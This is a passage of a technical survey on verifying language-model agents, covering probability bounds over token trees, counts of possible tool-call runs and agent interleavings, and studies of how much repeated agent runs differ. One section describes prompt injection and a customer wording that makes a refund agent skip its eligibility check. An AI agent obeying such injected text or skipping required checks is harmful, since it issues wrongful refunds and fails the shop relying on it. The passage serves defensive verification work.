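A k of 32,000 is high enough that the limit hardly matters, so the tree in the first row includes as many tokens as it takes to reach 90% at each step. The state and transition counts imply an average of about 28 tokens per step. The earlier figure of three was an average over many prompts, which hides the steps where the probability is spread over many more tokens. Lowering k to nine made the tree about 19 times smaller and reduced the male-term probability by about a fifth, as far as one can tell from such rounded figures.

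### Longer texts

Even without the k limit, the guaranteed share shrinks quickly as the text gets longer:

| α | 5 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹⁷ |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

To be sure of keeping 90% of the probability over 1,000 tokens, the tool would need an α of about 0.9999 at every step, so it would have to follow many tokens that it now discards. Keeping just two tokens at each step would produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts, or about 10³⁰¹, which is too large a tree to build. A low α makes the tree smaller but leaves nearly all of the probability outside it.

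### What the exact answer is about

Gross and colleagues describe their results as exact, and they are exact for the chain. Storm calculates the probability directly from it, so there is no sampling error, as there would be with a few hundred test runs. But the chain stops whenever the model picks a discarded token, while the model itself would continue past that token.

Gross and colleagues could have rescaled the kept probabilities to add up to 1, as top-k and top-p sampling do, but they used the original ones to stay close to how the language model itself works. Rescaling would make the result exact, with no discarded mass, for an operator who samples with the same α and k, but the result would no longer be a bound for the unrestricted model. For that operator, 0.0365 is still a lower bound, because rescaling can only make a kept text more probable. If the k limit never takes effect, rescaling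 makes a five-token text at most about three times as probable (1/0.8⁵), so the true value is at most 0.11.

Either way, the answer applies to one start text. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" in the start text with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" or "jock", male terms were considerably more likely after "athlete" and "champ" than after the other two. The answer also depends on the measure. For instance, if harm is measured with a list of forbidden phrases, a harmful text that avoids all of them counts as harmless.

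### Recording the discarded mass

Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb went further in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026), proving bounds of this kind and reporting how much probability the search discarded. Their new program drops tokens with a probability below 0.5% and paths with a total probability below 0.01%, and stops after 20 tokens.

They first tested it on a very small model with a vocabulary of 53 tokens, which turns the description of a machine part into a list of manufacturing steps. They tested eight versions of the model, trained on between 1% and 70% of the possible parts. The program built 37,554 trees, one for each test part and version. The average discarded mass was 86% for the version with the least training and 2.6% for the one with the most. The version trained on 15% of the parts got every test part right with greedy decoding, but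 9.3% of its probability was still on texts that the search had discarded.

One of the properties was that the steps come in the right order, with shaping first and finishing last. No kept path had them in the wrong order in the versions trained on 10% or more of the parts. Spieker and colleagues point out that this does not prove such errors are impossible, since the discarded paths may contain some. The recorded discarded mass shows that the probability of these errors is on average at most 15.5% for the version trained on 10% of the parts and 2.6% for the one trained on 70%.

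The program can also reopen the discarded branches that have the most probability. On a sample of 50 parts per version, five rounds of reopening lowered the median discarded probability from 2.7% to 2.1% for the best-trained version, but only from 92.9% to 91.9% for the worst. Much of what remained was spread over many continuations, each too improbable to pass the threshold.

Results were weaker for a model that writes chemical formulas, which has 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. Its trees averaged 13,150 states and took about eight minutes each to build. For the 90 prompts where the search found at least one valid molecule, finished formulas had a total probability of 0.248 on average, and valid ones 0.084. The remaining probability, about three quarters, was on texts that the search had cut off or rejected. Spieker and colleagues attribute this loss mainly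 to the 20-token limit, but on average only 1.8% of the probability reached that limit, so most of the loss must have another cause.

### Following the most probable texts first

Using a fixed threshold at each step can waste computation on texts that are already very improbable. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead always expands the most probable unfinished text in the whole tree. It separately adds up the probabilities of finished texts that obey a rule and those that break it, and counts the rest as undecided. In a toy example, a model has to write a command that lists files, and the rule forbids deleting files or changing permissions. After eight runs of the model, texts with a total probability of 0.58 obey the rule and texts with a total of 0.09 break it, so the probability of obeying the rule is between 0.58 and 0.91.

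Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one text per model run can resolve all texts above a given probability in fewer runs than theirs. A better search order therefore can't reduce the number of runs. They acknowledge that the number of texts still grows very quickly as answers get longer.

The experiments covered five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and answers of at most 32 tokens. One task used 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic answers. The average lower and upper bounds on the probability of a non-toxic answer were 0.022 and 0.237 for Llama-3.3-70B, and 0.566 and 0.786 for Qwen3-30B. Each prompt took about two minutes. The goal was to resolve every text with a probability above 0.1%, but the average gap between the bounds was 0.2 to 0.4, depending on the model.

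Other researchers compute only the lower bound, which can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, steer the search towards harmful answers of up to 128 tokens. In one test they proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷, while ordinary sampling with the same budget found none. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) similarly uses a pruned tree to find a lower bound on how likely a model is to reproduce a given text almost word for word.

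Proving that a model is safe is harder, because a harmless answer can take many forms. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In 301 cases on the toxicity task, the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse. The program proved that the chance of a toxic answer was above 10% in nine of these cases and at most 10% in only one. The other 291 remained undecided, mainly because the model could word its refusal in many ways, each with a very small probability.

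## How tool calls, arguments and results multiply the runs

The program surrounding an agent acts only on its tool calls, so most of the wording that makes a search through tokens take so much computation has no direct effect outside the agent. Counting calls instead of texts gives much smaller numbers, at least until the count includes arguments and results.

### Counting the refund agent's runs

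The refund agent has four tools. If a run has ten calls and only the tool names count, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible runs, which is a small number for a model checker.

Most calls also have arguments. Suppose the shop has 1,000 orders and a refund can be any of 500 amounts. Looking up an order and checking eligibility each take an order number, so there are 1,000 possible calls to each of these tools. A refund takes an order number and an amount, which gives 500,000 possible calls. Escalation takes no argument for now and adds one more. In total, the agent has 502,001 different calls to choose from at each step.

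Each call can also have several results. If each call can succeed, be refused or time out, for example, every sequence of ten calls has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible runs.

| What counts at each step | Options per step | Runs of ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | 4 | 1,048,576 |
| Tool name and result | 12 | 6.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Tool name and arguments | 502,001 | 1.0 × 10⁵⁷ |
| Tool name, arguments and result | 1,506,003 | 6.0 × 10⁶¹ |

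In general, if tool i accepts aᵢ different combinations of arguments and each call has one of rᵢ results, the number of options per step is

b = Σ aᵢ · rᵢ

and there are bⁿ runs of exactly n steps. Real runs vary in length, because the agent can stop after any call and answer the customer. The number of runs with at most N steps is

1 + b + b² + … + bᴺ = (bᴺ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1)

Counting tool names alone, with N = 10, there are 1,398,101 possible runs. Three quarters of them have the full ten steps, so allowing the agent to stop early adds little. A rule that ends the run can make a larger difference. If the agent stops once it escalates the case to a human, only 118,097 runs remain.

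These formulas count every run the tools permit, including ones no sensible agent would make, such as ten refunds in a row. They also assume that the agent has the same options at every step. When the options depend on earlier steps, one has to count the runs in each branch of the tree and add the counts together.

The shop can reduce the number of possible sequences without changing the model. If the program takes the order number from the customer's account, the model chooses only the tool and the amount. This leaves 503 possible calls per step and about 10²⁷ sequences of ten calls. If the program also fixes the amount at the full price, the model chooses only the tool, and the number of sequences falls back to 1,048,576.

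### Arguments in free text

Treating escalation as a call without an argument was a simplification. In Hydari and Iqbal's support agent, an escalation call includes a reason, which the model writes in its own words. About 9.5 × 10⁹³ different 20-token reasons are possible, so this field alone adds far more possible calls than all the orders and amounts together.

Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that many tools accept arguments from infinite domains, such as arbitrary strings or real numbers. Their theory needs a finite set of actions, so they assume these arguments can be grouped, for example by treating all invalid inputs as one symbol. Grouping works for a refund amount, because the program can reject anything that isn't on a list of allowed amounts. It is harder to justify when the argument is a written explanation that a colleague will read and act on.

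Coding agents rely heavily on free text. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 28.5 million tool calls by agents working on public software projects on GitHub. File operations made up 39.9% of the calls and shell interaction, mostly running commands, 37.4%. A shell command is a small program, so a single tool name can stand for anything from listing a folder to deleting it. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) likewise finds that "tool call" covers very different actions, including reading a file, fetching a web page and delegating work to another agent.

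### Tools and steps in practice

The number of published agent tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, according to *How are AI agents used?* (2026). A single agent has access to far fewer. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 43 developers' everyday use of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. It found 54 different tools in Claude Code and 31 in Codex. Three tools accounted for over 80% of calls in Claude Code and 95% in Codex.

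The number of steps varies much more. The table shows how many calls these agents made per request and per session (a conversation that may contain many requests). It also shows how many sequences of that length three tool names allow:

| | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per request | 2 | 30 | 113 |
| Sequences of three names | 9 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10⁵³ |
| Calls per session | 25 | 176 | 1,438 |
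| Sequences of three names | 8 × 10¹¹ | 9 × 10⁸³ | 10⁶⁸⁶ |

A person could write out all the tool-name sequences for a typical request by hand, but a long request has too many for any checker that follows each sequence separately. Agents on GitHub make more calls, with an average of 45.6 per session according to Richards and colleagues. They define a session as one execution of the agent, so the closest comparison is the average of 10.8 calls per request reported by Zhu and colleagues.

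Business agents tend to run for fewer steps. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) analyzes survey answers from people who build agents, covering 86 systems in use or in pilot tests. Of the 60 systems for which the number of steps was reported, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. In 16 of 20 more detailed case studies, the developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One insurance agent, for example, always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The order of tasks in such an agent varies little, but the arguments and results can still vary. The survey dates from 2025 and drew partly on the researchers' own networks, so the percentages may not hold for agents in general.

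### From one token to a different run

A difference of one token may affect only the wording around a tool call, but it can also change the call itself. Suppose a customer asks about order A173, and the model writes that number in one run but A178 in another. The second call is also valid, so the program executes it and adds another customer's order to the context. The model then checks whether A178 is eligible for a refund, finds that it is, and refunds it, so the two runs differ in every call and in their effect on the shop's accounts.

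Hydari and Iqbal give a similar example with two database queries. One selects records whose status is "active", and the other selects those whose status is "active" or "pending". The queries differ by a few tokens, but the second can return many more records, and the agent may then act on all of them.

The earlier two runs differ, the more steps the difference can affect. If they differ at the second of ten calls, eight calls remain, and with four tool names each run can continue with any of 65,536 sequences of tool names. How often repeated runs actually diverge has to be measured.

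Two runs that have diverged could in principle converge again if the agent removed the differing text from its context. In 9.7% of the sessions recorded by Zhu and colleagues, the agent replaced earlier text with a summary at least once. But the model also writes these summaries, so they are likely to differ between runs. Changing the context also doesn't reverse a refund already paid in one of the runs.

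### Results that someone else writes

Three results per call is a reasonable assumption for an eligibility check, but not for a tool that returns text. In one test in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics*, calls that delegated work to another agent returned over 1,600 tokens each. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁷⁵¹⁸ possible texts of 1,600 tokens.

Much of what a coding agent reads comes from outside the model. In Zhu and colleagues' data, Claude Code's input after a tool result was on average 1,746 tokens longer than at the previous step, while the model wrote an average of 690 tokens per step. For Codex, the figures were 1,783 and 415. That means roughly 60% of the new text in Claude Code and 77% in Codex came from elsewhere, mainly from tools.

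An engineer can use past messages to assign probabilities to the outside texts that result from time-outs and other accidents, because she can measure how often these happen. She can't do this for texts written by someone who wants the agent to fail.

For example, suppose one customer message in a million contains wording that makes the refund agent skip the eligibility check half the time. For ordinary customers, the probability of a wrongful refund is then one in two million per message. A fraudster who discovers the wording will use it every time, which raises his probability to one half. This higher rate won't appear in past messages until he starts. Web pages and files carry the same risk, since anyone who can edit them can insert instructions for the agent, an attack called prompt injection.

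A Markov decision process handles this by averaging over the model's random draws and taking the maximum over the outsider's choices:

x(s) = maxₒ Σ P(s′ | s, o) · x(s′)

Here x(s) is the highest probability of a rule violation that an outsider can cause from state s, and o is a text the outsider can send. The best choice of o depends on the state, so the calculation covers an attacker who reads each of the agent's replies before writing the next message. In the example, x is at least one half.

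The worst case can also be too pessimistic. If the shop's own database is among the outsiders, the worst case includes a database that marks every order as eligible, and no agent could then avoid wrongful refunds. Koohestani and colleagues let the engineer restrict which strategies the checker includes. For the refund agent, she could use measured probabilities for time-outs, model the database as fixed code and leave only the customer's messages open. Even then, there are far too many possible messages for a program to find the maximum by trying each one.

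### Several agents at once

When several agents work at the same time, the order of their steps also matters. Two agents with ten steps each produce 20 steps in total, and an order is settled once one knows which ten of the 20 places belong to the first agent. This gives 20!/(10! · 10!) = 184,756 orders. In general, agents with n₁, …, n_k steps can interleave in

(n₁ + … + n_k)! / (n₁! · … · n_k!)

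orders. For three agents with ten steps each, this is about 5.6 × 10¹². It multiplies the number of things each agent can do: two refund agents with four tool names each have 4²⁰ × 184,756, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, joint runs.

Some systems now run hundreds of agents together. For a version released in April 2026, Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* lists a maximum of 300 subagents at once and more than 4,000 tool calls in one task. Kimi, the company's product site, had listed 100 subagents and over 1,500 calls for the January version. If 300 agents made 13 calls each, the calls could interleave in about 10⁹³⁷⁵ orders. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes hundreds of agents at the code-editor company Cursor working on one project and writing over a million lines of code. According to Fortune (2026), one such project ran for a week without human intervention. These figures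 come from the companies themselves and show what the systems can do, not how people typically use them.

The formula treats each step as a single moment. But an agent reads something, spends seconds or minutes generating text, and then acts, and others may act in between. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) describes a travel-booking agent that reads "14 June" from a shared record and begins to write a flight booking. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent books the flight for 14 June, although no component has failed. To include such cases, a checker has to treat reading and acting as separate events. Two agents with ten steps each then have 40 events, which can interleave in about 1.4 × 10¹¹ orders.

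Khan used a model checker to explore a small model of agents that share memory, in which the agents read and write abstract values instead of text. With two agents, one shared memory cell and three operations, the checker found 9,348,770 states and finished in 38 seconds. With three agents and either six or nine operations, it passed 150 million states in each case and had not finished after ten minutes. It had found no violation by then, but Khan points out that the states it didn't reach could still contain one. Finding a violation in a small model is more informative, because the same violation can occur with more agents if the extra ones do nothing.

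A single agent can run into the same problem if it makes several calls at once. In Zhu and colleagues' data, agents made an average of 1.2 calls per step, and the 99th percentile was four. Four simultaneous calls can finish in 24 different orders. Khan showed that LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, can run an agent's calls in a different order than the agent intended. This is serious when the calls send emails or payments, which can't be taken back.

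Dantas and colleagues note that model checking a single agent takes polynomial time in the size of the model, but checking several agents running together is PSPACE-complete in the combined size of the components. All known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case. The two studies of multi-agent verification in their survey avoid this by modelling the agents as a single thread, which leaves out the interleaving of the agents' steps.

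### Skipping orders that make no difference

Many orderings of the same steps lead to the same outcome. If one agent looks up order A173 and another looks up order B204, it doesn't matter who goes first. Two steps are independent if both orderings lead to the same state and neither step can enable or prevent the other. Partial-order reduction follows only one ordering of independent steps. The checker still has to follow both orderings if the property being checked depends on which step came first.

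Suppose two agents each carry out ten fixed steps and share nothing. A state then records only how many steps each agent has completed, from 0 to 10, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 states. Partial-order reduction explores only one ordering of the steps and visits 21 of these states.

Now suppose both agents write every step to a shared log. The log records the order of the steps, so different orders never lead to the same state, and the number of states rises to 705,431. Partial-order reduction can't skip any of them, because no step of one agent is independent of any step of the other.

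In most cases, only some of the agents' steps affect each other. If two agents each write to a shared file in d of their ten steps and the other steps are independent, the number of orders that can affect the result is (2d)!/(d! · d!). This is 2 when d is 1, 252 when d is 5 and 184,756 when d is 10.

Language-model agents tend to have many dependent steps. Everything an agent reads goes into its context, and the context affects all its later choices. Whether another agent's message arrives before or after a tool result can therefore change the rest of the run, even if the message contains nothing important.

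It is also hard to know in advance which steps are independent. *CoAgent* (2026) considers agents that work in parallel on the same code, computer cluster or document. These agents read broadly and in ways that are difficult to predict, and their changes take effect immediately. A checker that can't determine which files a shell command will touch has to assume that it may affect any of them. Two steps that only read are usually independent, but agents increasingly make changes as well. In *How are AI agents used?*, tools that change their environment rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over 16 months.

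Developers can make more steps independent by separating the agents. GitHub runs each session in a fresh sandbox, as Richards and colleagues describe, so two sessions' file edits can't conflict until someone combines the results. If agents must share a record, the program can lock it from when one agent reads it until that agent finishes writing. If every step uses the record, locking turns the 40 events in the earlier example back into 20 indivisible steps and reduces the number of possible orders from 1.4 × 10¹¹ to 184,756. In Khan's tests, locking raised the cost to as much as 1.6 times the original with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

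*CoAgent* goes further and fixes one order when the agents start. If a later change affects something an agent has already read, the program notifies the agent, which decides whether its plan still works and repairs it if necessary. Once all the agents finish, the result should match the chosen order. A checker would then need to consider only that order, provided the language model correctly identifies which parts of its plan to repair.

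## How much repeated runs of one agent differ

Researchers measure how often an agent's runs diverge by giving it the same task several times and comparing the trajectories. If the sequence of tool names stayed nearly the same and only the wording and tool arguments varied, a small model of named actions could describe the agent fairly well.

### Tool names and arguments

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, tests whether agents vary less in the tools they choose than in the arguments they pass to those tools. Six models each carried out 19 office tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. One task was to find Alice's address and email her that a meeting had moved. The temperature was 1.0, the default for most providers. Yagubyan simulated the ten tools and made the same call always return the same result, so all the variation came from the models.

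Tool sequence similarity (TSS) compares the tool names of two runs. It uses the edit distance d, the smallest number of names one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other:

TSS = 1 − d / (length of the longer sequence)

Argument consistency compares the two runs' first calls, then their second calls, and so on. For each pair of calls, it divides the number of argument settings they share by the number of distinct settings across the two calls. If two calls have three arguments each and one differs, they share two of four distinct settings and score 0.5. Both measures are averages over pairs of runs and lie between 0 and 1.

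On average, tool names scored 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.90) and arguments 0.69 (0.64 to 0.74). Names scored higher for every model and every type of task:

| Model | Tool names | Arguments | Distinct name sequences in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
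| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |

Names were clearly steadier than arguments for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. For the other three models the confidence intervals for names and arguments overlap, and Llama's names were hardly steadier than its arguments. Vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", scored lowest on both measures, with 0.79 for names and 0.52 for arguments. The final answers to the user were identical in fewer than 5% of cases.

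The comparison favours names, because argument consistency counts a step as zero whenever the two runs call different tools. Suppose one run of the refund agent looks up the order, checks eligibility and issues the refund, while another skips the look-up and otherwise makes the same calls. The names score 0.67, but the arguments score zero, because skipping the look-up moves every later call one place earlier. Yagubyan acknowledges this problem. As a rough correction, if the names matched at 87% of the compared steps, the arguments of matching calls would score about 0.79. Arguments therefore probably vary more than names, but by less than the gap between the two averages. Some of the remaining difference is trivial, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another.

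### Longer and less predictable tasks

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) counts how many different action sequences an agent produces. Four models answered 200 questions ten times each at temperature 0.7, using tools to search for documents, open one and give an answer. In a smaller test at temperature zero, they answered 20 questions five times each. They also worked on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, five times each at temperature 0.5. For these tasks, Mehta reports how much the number of steps varied (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

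| Model | Distinct sequences, ten runs at T = 0.7 | Distinct sequences, five runs at T = 0 | Variation in number of steps, coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 1.0 | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 2.3 | 69% |

Runs tend to diverge early. Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on half the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which covers 60,000 SWE-bench runs with three models, also finds that runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. An agent's score on the whole benchmark varies by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run.

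*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 26 airline customer-service tasks and 165 general assistant tasks, running each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. One measure compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, and another uses edit distance to compare the order of the actions. The agents scored much higher on the first measure, so they tended to choose similar actions in a different order.

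Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, compared runs by summary statistics instead of matching their actions one by one. They took 9,191 existing trajectories by six agents on SWE-bench tasks and reduced each to 12 features, such as length and the share of edits and errors. They then trained a program to predict success from these features. Two runs are similar if the same features raise or lower the program's prediction in similar proportions, with a score of 1 for identical proportions.

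On tasks with at least three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.81, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.56 and three Llama models between 0.30 and 0.35. When Banerjee and Raichura compared runs on different tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored 0.83, but the Llama models scored below 0.09. This suggests that repeated runs on one task may be a poor guide to how an agent approaches another.

But the size of the gap depends heavily on the method. A direct comparison of the features gave all six agents scores between 0.28 and 0.54 across tasks, and the Claude models no longer stood out. The Llama models all ran inside the same surrounding program, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers used existing trajectories, so they could not test the effect of temperature.

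### Comparing actions taken in the same situation

Once two runs have diverged, the agent may face quite different situations when it makes its third call in each. Comparing those calls then mixes differences in how the agent responds to the same situation with differences in the situations it met.

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, address this with an idea from bisimulation, which defines when two states behave alike. Two states are bisimilar if they give the same immediate result and lead to states that are themselves bisimilar. Recursive semantic divergence (RSD) starts two independent runs from the same history s and adds up their disagreements:

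U(s, s) = E[Σ γᵗ · d(aₜ, a′ₜ)]

Here aₜ and a′ₜ are the actions of the two runs t steps after the start, and E is the average over pairs of runs. The distance d is 0 for equivalent actions, 1 for contradictory ones and 0.5 for unclear cases. The factor γ, set to 0.8, makes later disagreements count less. A small network learns to estimate U from recorded runs, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judging the pairs of actions.

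RSD pairs the runs' actions by position, even after the runs have diverged, and only the starting history is guaranteed to be the same. In an example from Abichandani and colleagues, one run books a hotel and then a flight, while another books the flight first. Both pairs of bookings count as contradictions, although the outcome is the same. GPT-4.1 judged as contradictory 94% of the pairs of calls that used the same tool with different arguments, and all of the pairs that used different tools, so RSD hardly distinguishes a changed argument from a changed tool.

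Small Qwen models ran eight tasks from each of two benchmarks, eight times per task, at temperature zero. The seven-billion-parameter model had an average divergence of 0.67 on general assistant tasks and 0.87 on airline customer service. Training it to reduce U lowered the divergence on general assistant tasks to 0.32 but did not change it on airline customer service.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, do realign the runs. They merge all runs of a task into a graph, in which each node is a state that at least one run reached and each arrow is an action. At each node v, they compute Sᵥ, the share of pairs of runs that took exactly the same action there, including its arguments. The score for the whole task is

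S = Σ nᵥ · Sᵥ / (total number of actions in all runs)

where nᵥ is the number of runs that reached the node. A node that only one run reached counts as zero.

They ran GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B ten times on each of 502 tasks at temperature 1.0. The tasks came from a text-based household (ALFWorld), a set of simulated apps (AppWorld) and an online shop (WebShop). One household task was to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. Five runs began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop, so 20 of the 45 pairs of runs agreed on the first action, and Sᵥ there was 0.44. All ten runs later reached a second countertop and took the same actions from there on. The ten runs contained 60 actions in total, but the graph has only 11 states.

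### What the measures disagree about

A small example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose a travel agent books a hotel, books a flight and emails a confirmation. In a second run it makes the same three calls but books the flight first. In a third run it keeps the original order but books the hotel for the wrong date, which is one of that call's three arguments. The table compares each of these runs with the original:

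| Measure | Flight first | Wrong hotel date |
|---|---|---|
| How often each tool occurs (1 = same) | 1 | 1 |
| Tool sequence similarity (1 = same) | 0.33 | 1 |
| Argument consistency (1 = same) | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| RSD (0 = same) | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| GraphACM, states record the order of bookings (1 = same) | 0 | 0 |
| GraphACM, states ignore the order of bookings (1 = same) | 0.33 | 0 |

A customer would mind the wrong date far more than the changed order. Tool sequence similarity, argument consistency and RSD all score the changed order as the bigger difference, and only the last version of GraphACM scores the wrong date as worse. For the simulated apps, Ma and colleagues used a different version, in which the state contains the sequence of all successful changes. Under that definition, once two runs make the same bookings in a different order, they never reach the same state again.

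Ignoring the order can also be wrong. If each state recorded only which calls the refund agent had made, a run that checked eligibility before the refund would end in the same state as a run that checked afterwards, although only the first run obeys the rule. Ma and colleagues list this dependence on how states are defined among the limitations of their method.

### Whether variation predicts failure

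In most of these data, agents fail more often on tasks where their runs differ more. Mehta found that the four models were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where ten runs produced at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% where they produced four or more. Much of this is because hard questions cause both errors and variation. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the correlation between variation and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and close to zero for Claude.

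In Yagubyan's experiment, agents succeeded 90% of the time when their tool names had a consistency score of at least 0.90 and 61% of the time when the score was lower. Argument consistency had no significant relation to success. Yagubyan takes this as evidence that variation in arguments is harmless, but one wrong argument can do serious damage. The difference between the tool-name and argument results partly follows from the scoring, because a run failed if it left out a required tool, while only its key arguments had to match a pattern.

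Ma and colleagues compared how well several measures separate tasks an agent usually solves from tasks it usually fails. They report the probability that a randomly chosen solved task has a higher consistency score than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing would give 0.5. GraphACM reached 0.81 on average, argument consistency 0.73, tool sequence similarity 0.67 and the number of distinct sequences 0.63. Asking the model whether it had succeeded gave 0.77.

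Ignoring arguments lowered GraphACM's average slightly, to 0.79. The loss was largest in the household tasks, where "go to" is not very informative without a destination. In the simulated apps, which have many specific tools, using names alone improved the score slightly. GraphACM did worst in the online shop, at 0.64 to 0.72, probably because failed runs follow much the same routine of searching, choosing a product and buying it.

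Agents can also be consistently wrong. In Mehta's experiment, 61% of the questions that Claude usually got wrong had at most two distinct sequences. Abichandani and colleagues found one task on which training for consistency made an agent fail more regularly, and its average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125. A refund agent that skipped the eligibility check in every run would score perfectly on all of these consistency measures.

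### Newer and larger models

Newer and larger models are not reliably more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues covered models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Overall reliability, which combines consistency with robustness and the ability to predict failures, improved only slightly over that period. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

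In the other studies, too, larger or newer models were not always more consistent. Tool names varied slightly less between runs for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini than for their larger versions, although the differences are within the margin of error. In Banerjee and Raichura's data, Llama with 405 billion parameters was about as consistent on repeated tasks as Llama with 8 billion, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less consistent than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the general assistant tasks in Abichandani and colleagues, the larger Qwen-2.5 model's progress varied much less from run to run than the smaller one's, but the two Qwen-3.5 models varied by about the same amount.

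### Few sequences seen, few sequences possible

The average number of distinct sequences in ten runs doesn't show how many sequences an agent can produce. Mehta found an average of 2.3 for Claude, but very different agents can have that average. Suppose one agent has exactly three sequences, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Another follows one sequence 87% of the time and otherwise picks at random from a billion others. Both average 2.3 distinct sequences in ten runs. The second agent even looks more consistent when runs are compared in pairs, since 76% of its pairs are identical, compared with 66% for the first.

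Like the branching factor for text, these measures mostly show where the probability is concentrated, and little about rare actions. The guarantee that Abichandani and colleagues prove for RSD has the same limitation. If U is 0.1, at least 80% of the agent's next actions belong to one class of equivalent actions, but the rest could be spread over any number of actions, including forbidden ones.

Additional runs keep producing new outcomes. In *SWE-agent* (2024), an agent using GPT-4 attempted a set of software problems six times and solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of them each time. The solved problems varied between runs, and together the six runs solved 32.7% of the set. On average, the sixth run solved 1.3% of the problems that the other five had all failed. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test of agents that operate a scientific simulator, reports a similar case in which the total score had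 a standard deviation of only 5.5 points, but 59% of the questions changed between right and wrong across reruns.

In some settings, repeated runs produce many distinct sequences. On the simulated apps, where runs averaged 16 to 28 steps, Ma and colleagues found that the number of distinct sequences was almost useless for telling solved tasks from failed ones. This is probably because nearly all ten runs of every task were different, which would put almost every task at the maximum of ten.

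A low count can also result from the sampling settings rather than the model. Mehta's first runs of Gemini at temperature 0.7 were identical more than 99% of the time, because the provider's service didn't fully apply the temperature unless the user also set top-p below 1. After Mehta set top-p to 0.95, the average rose to 3.2 distinct sequences.

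## Replacing text with a finite set of actions and checking every path

Repeated runs show what an agent has done. To cover everything it could do, an engineer can describe each step by the name of the action instead of its text, and merge situations whose differences don't matter for the rule being checked. That may leave few enough states for a model checker to visit them all.

### From text to a named action

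The parser turns the model's text into an action. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, write the whole route from a situation to an action as three functions:

π(s) = O(f(I(s)))

The encoder I describes the situation s in a prompt, the language model f responds with text, and the parser O reads an action from that text. If the text doesn't name a valid action, the parser either returns a default action or raises an error.

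The action alphabet is the finite set of named actions. For the refund agent, these are looking up an order, checking eligibility, issuing a refund and escalating. If the parser assigns a fifth symbol, "invalid", to any text it can't parse, every possible text has a symbol. A checker can then cover all 9.5 × 10⁹³ texts of 20 tokens by trying only five symbols.

A tool schema lists each tool's arguments and the types or values they may take. The parser checks each call against the schema, so a refund of an amount that isn't on the shop's list becomes "invalid". In what follows, the program fills in the order number and the amount, so the model chooses only the tool's name.

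The model being checked must also include what the real program does when it receives invalid output. The program might ask the language model to try again, which changes nothing outside the agent, or carry out a default action, which could have outside effects.

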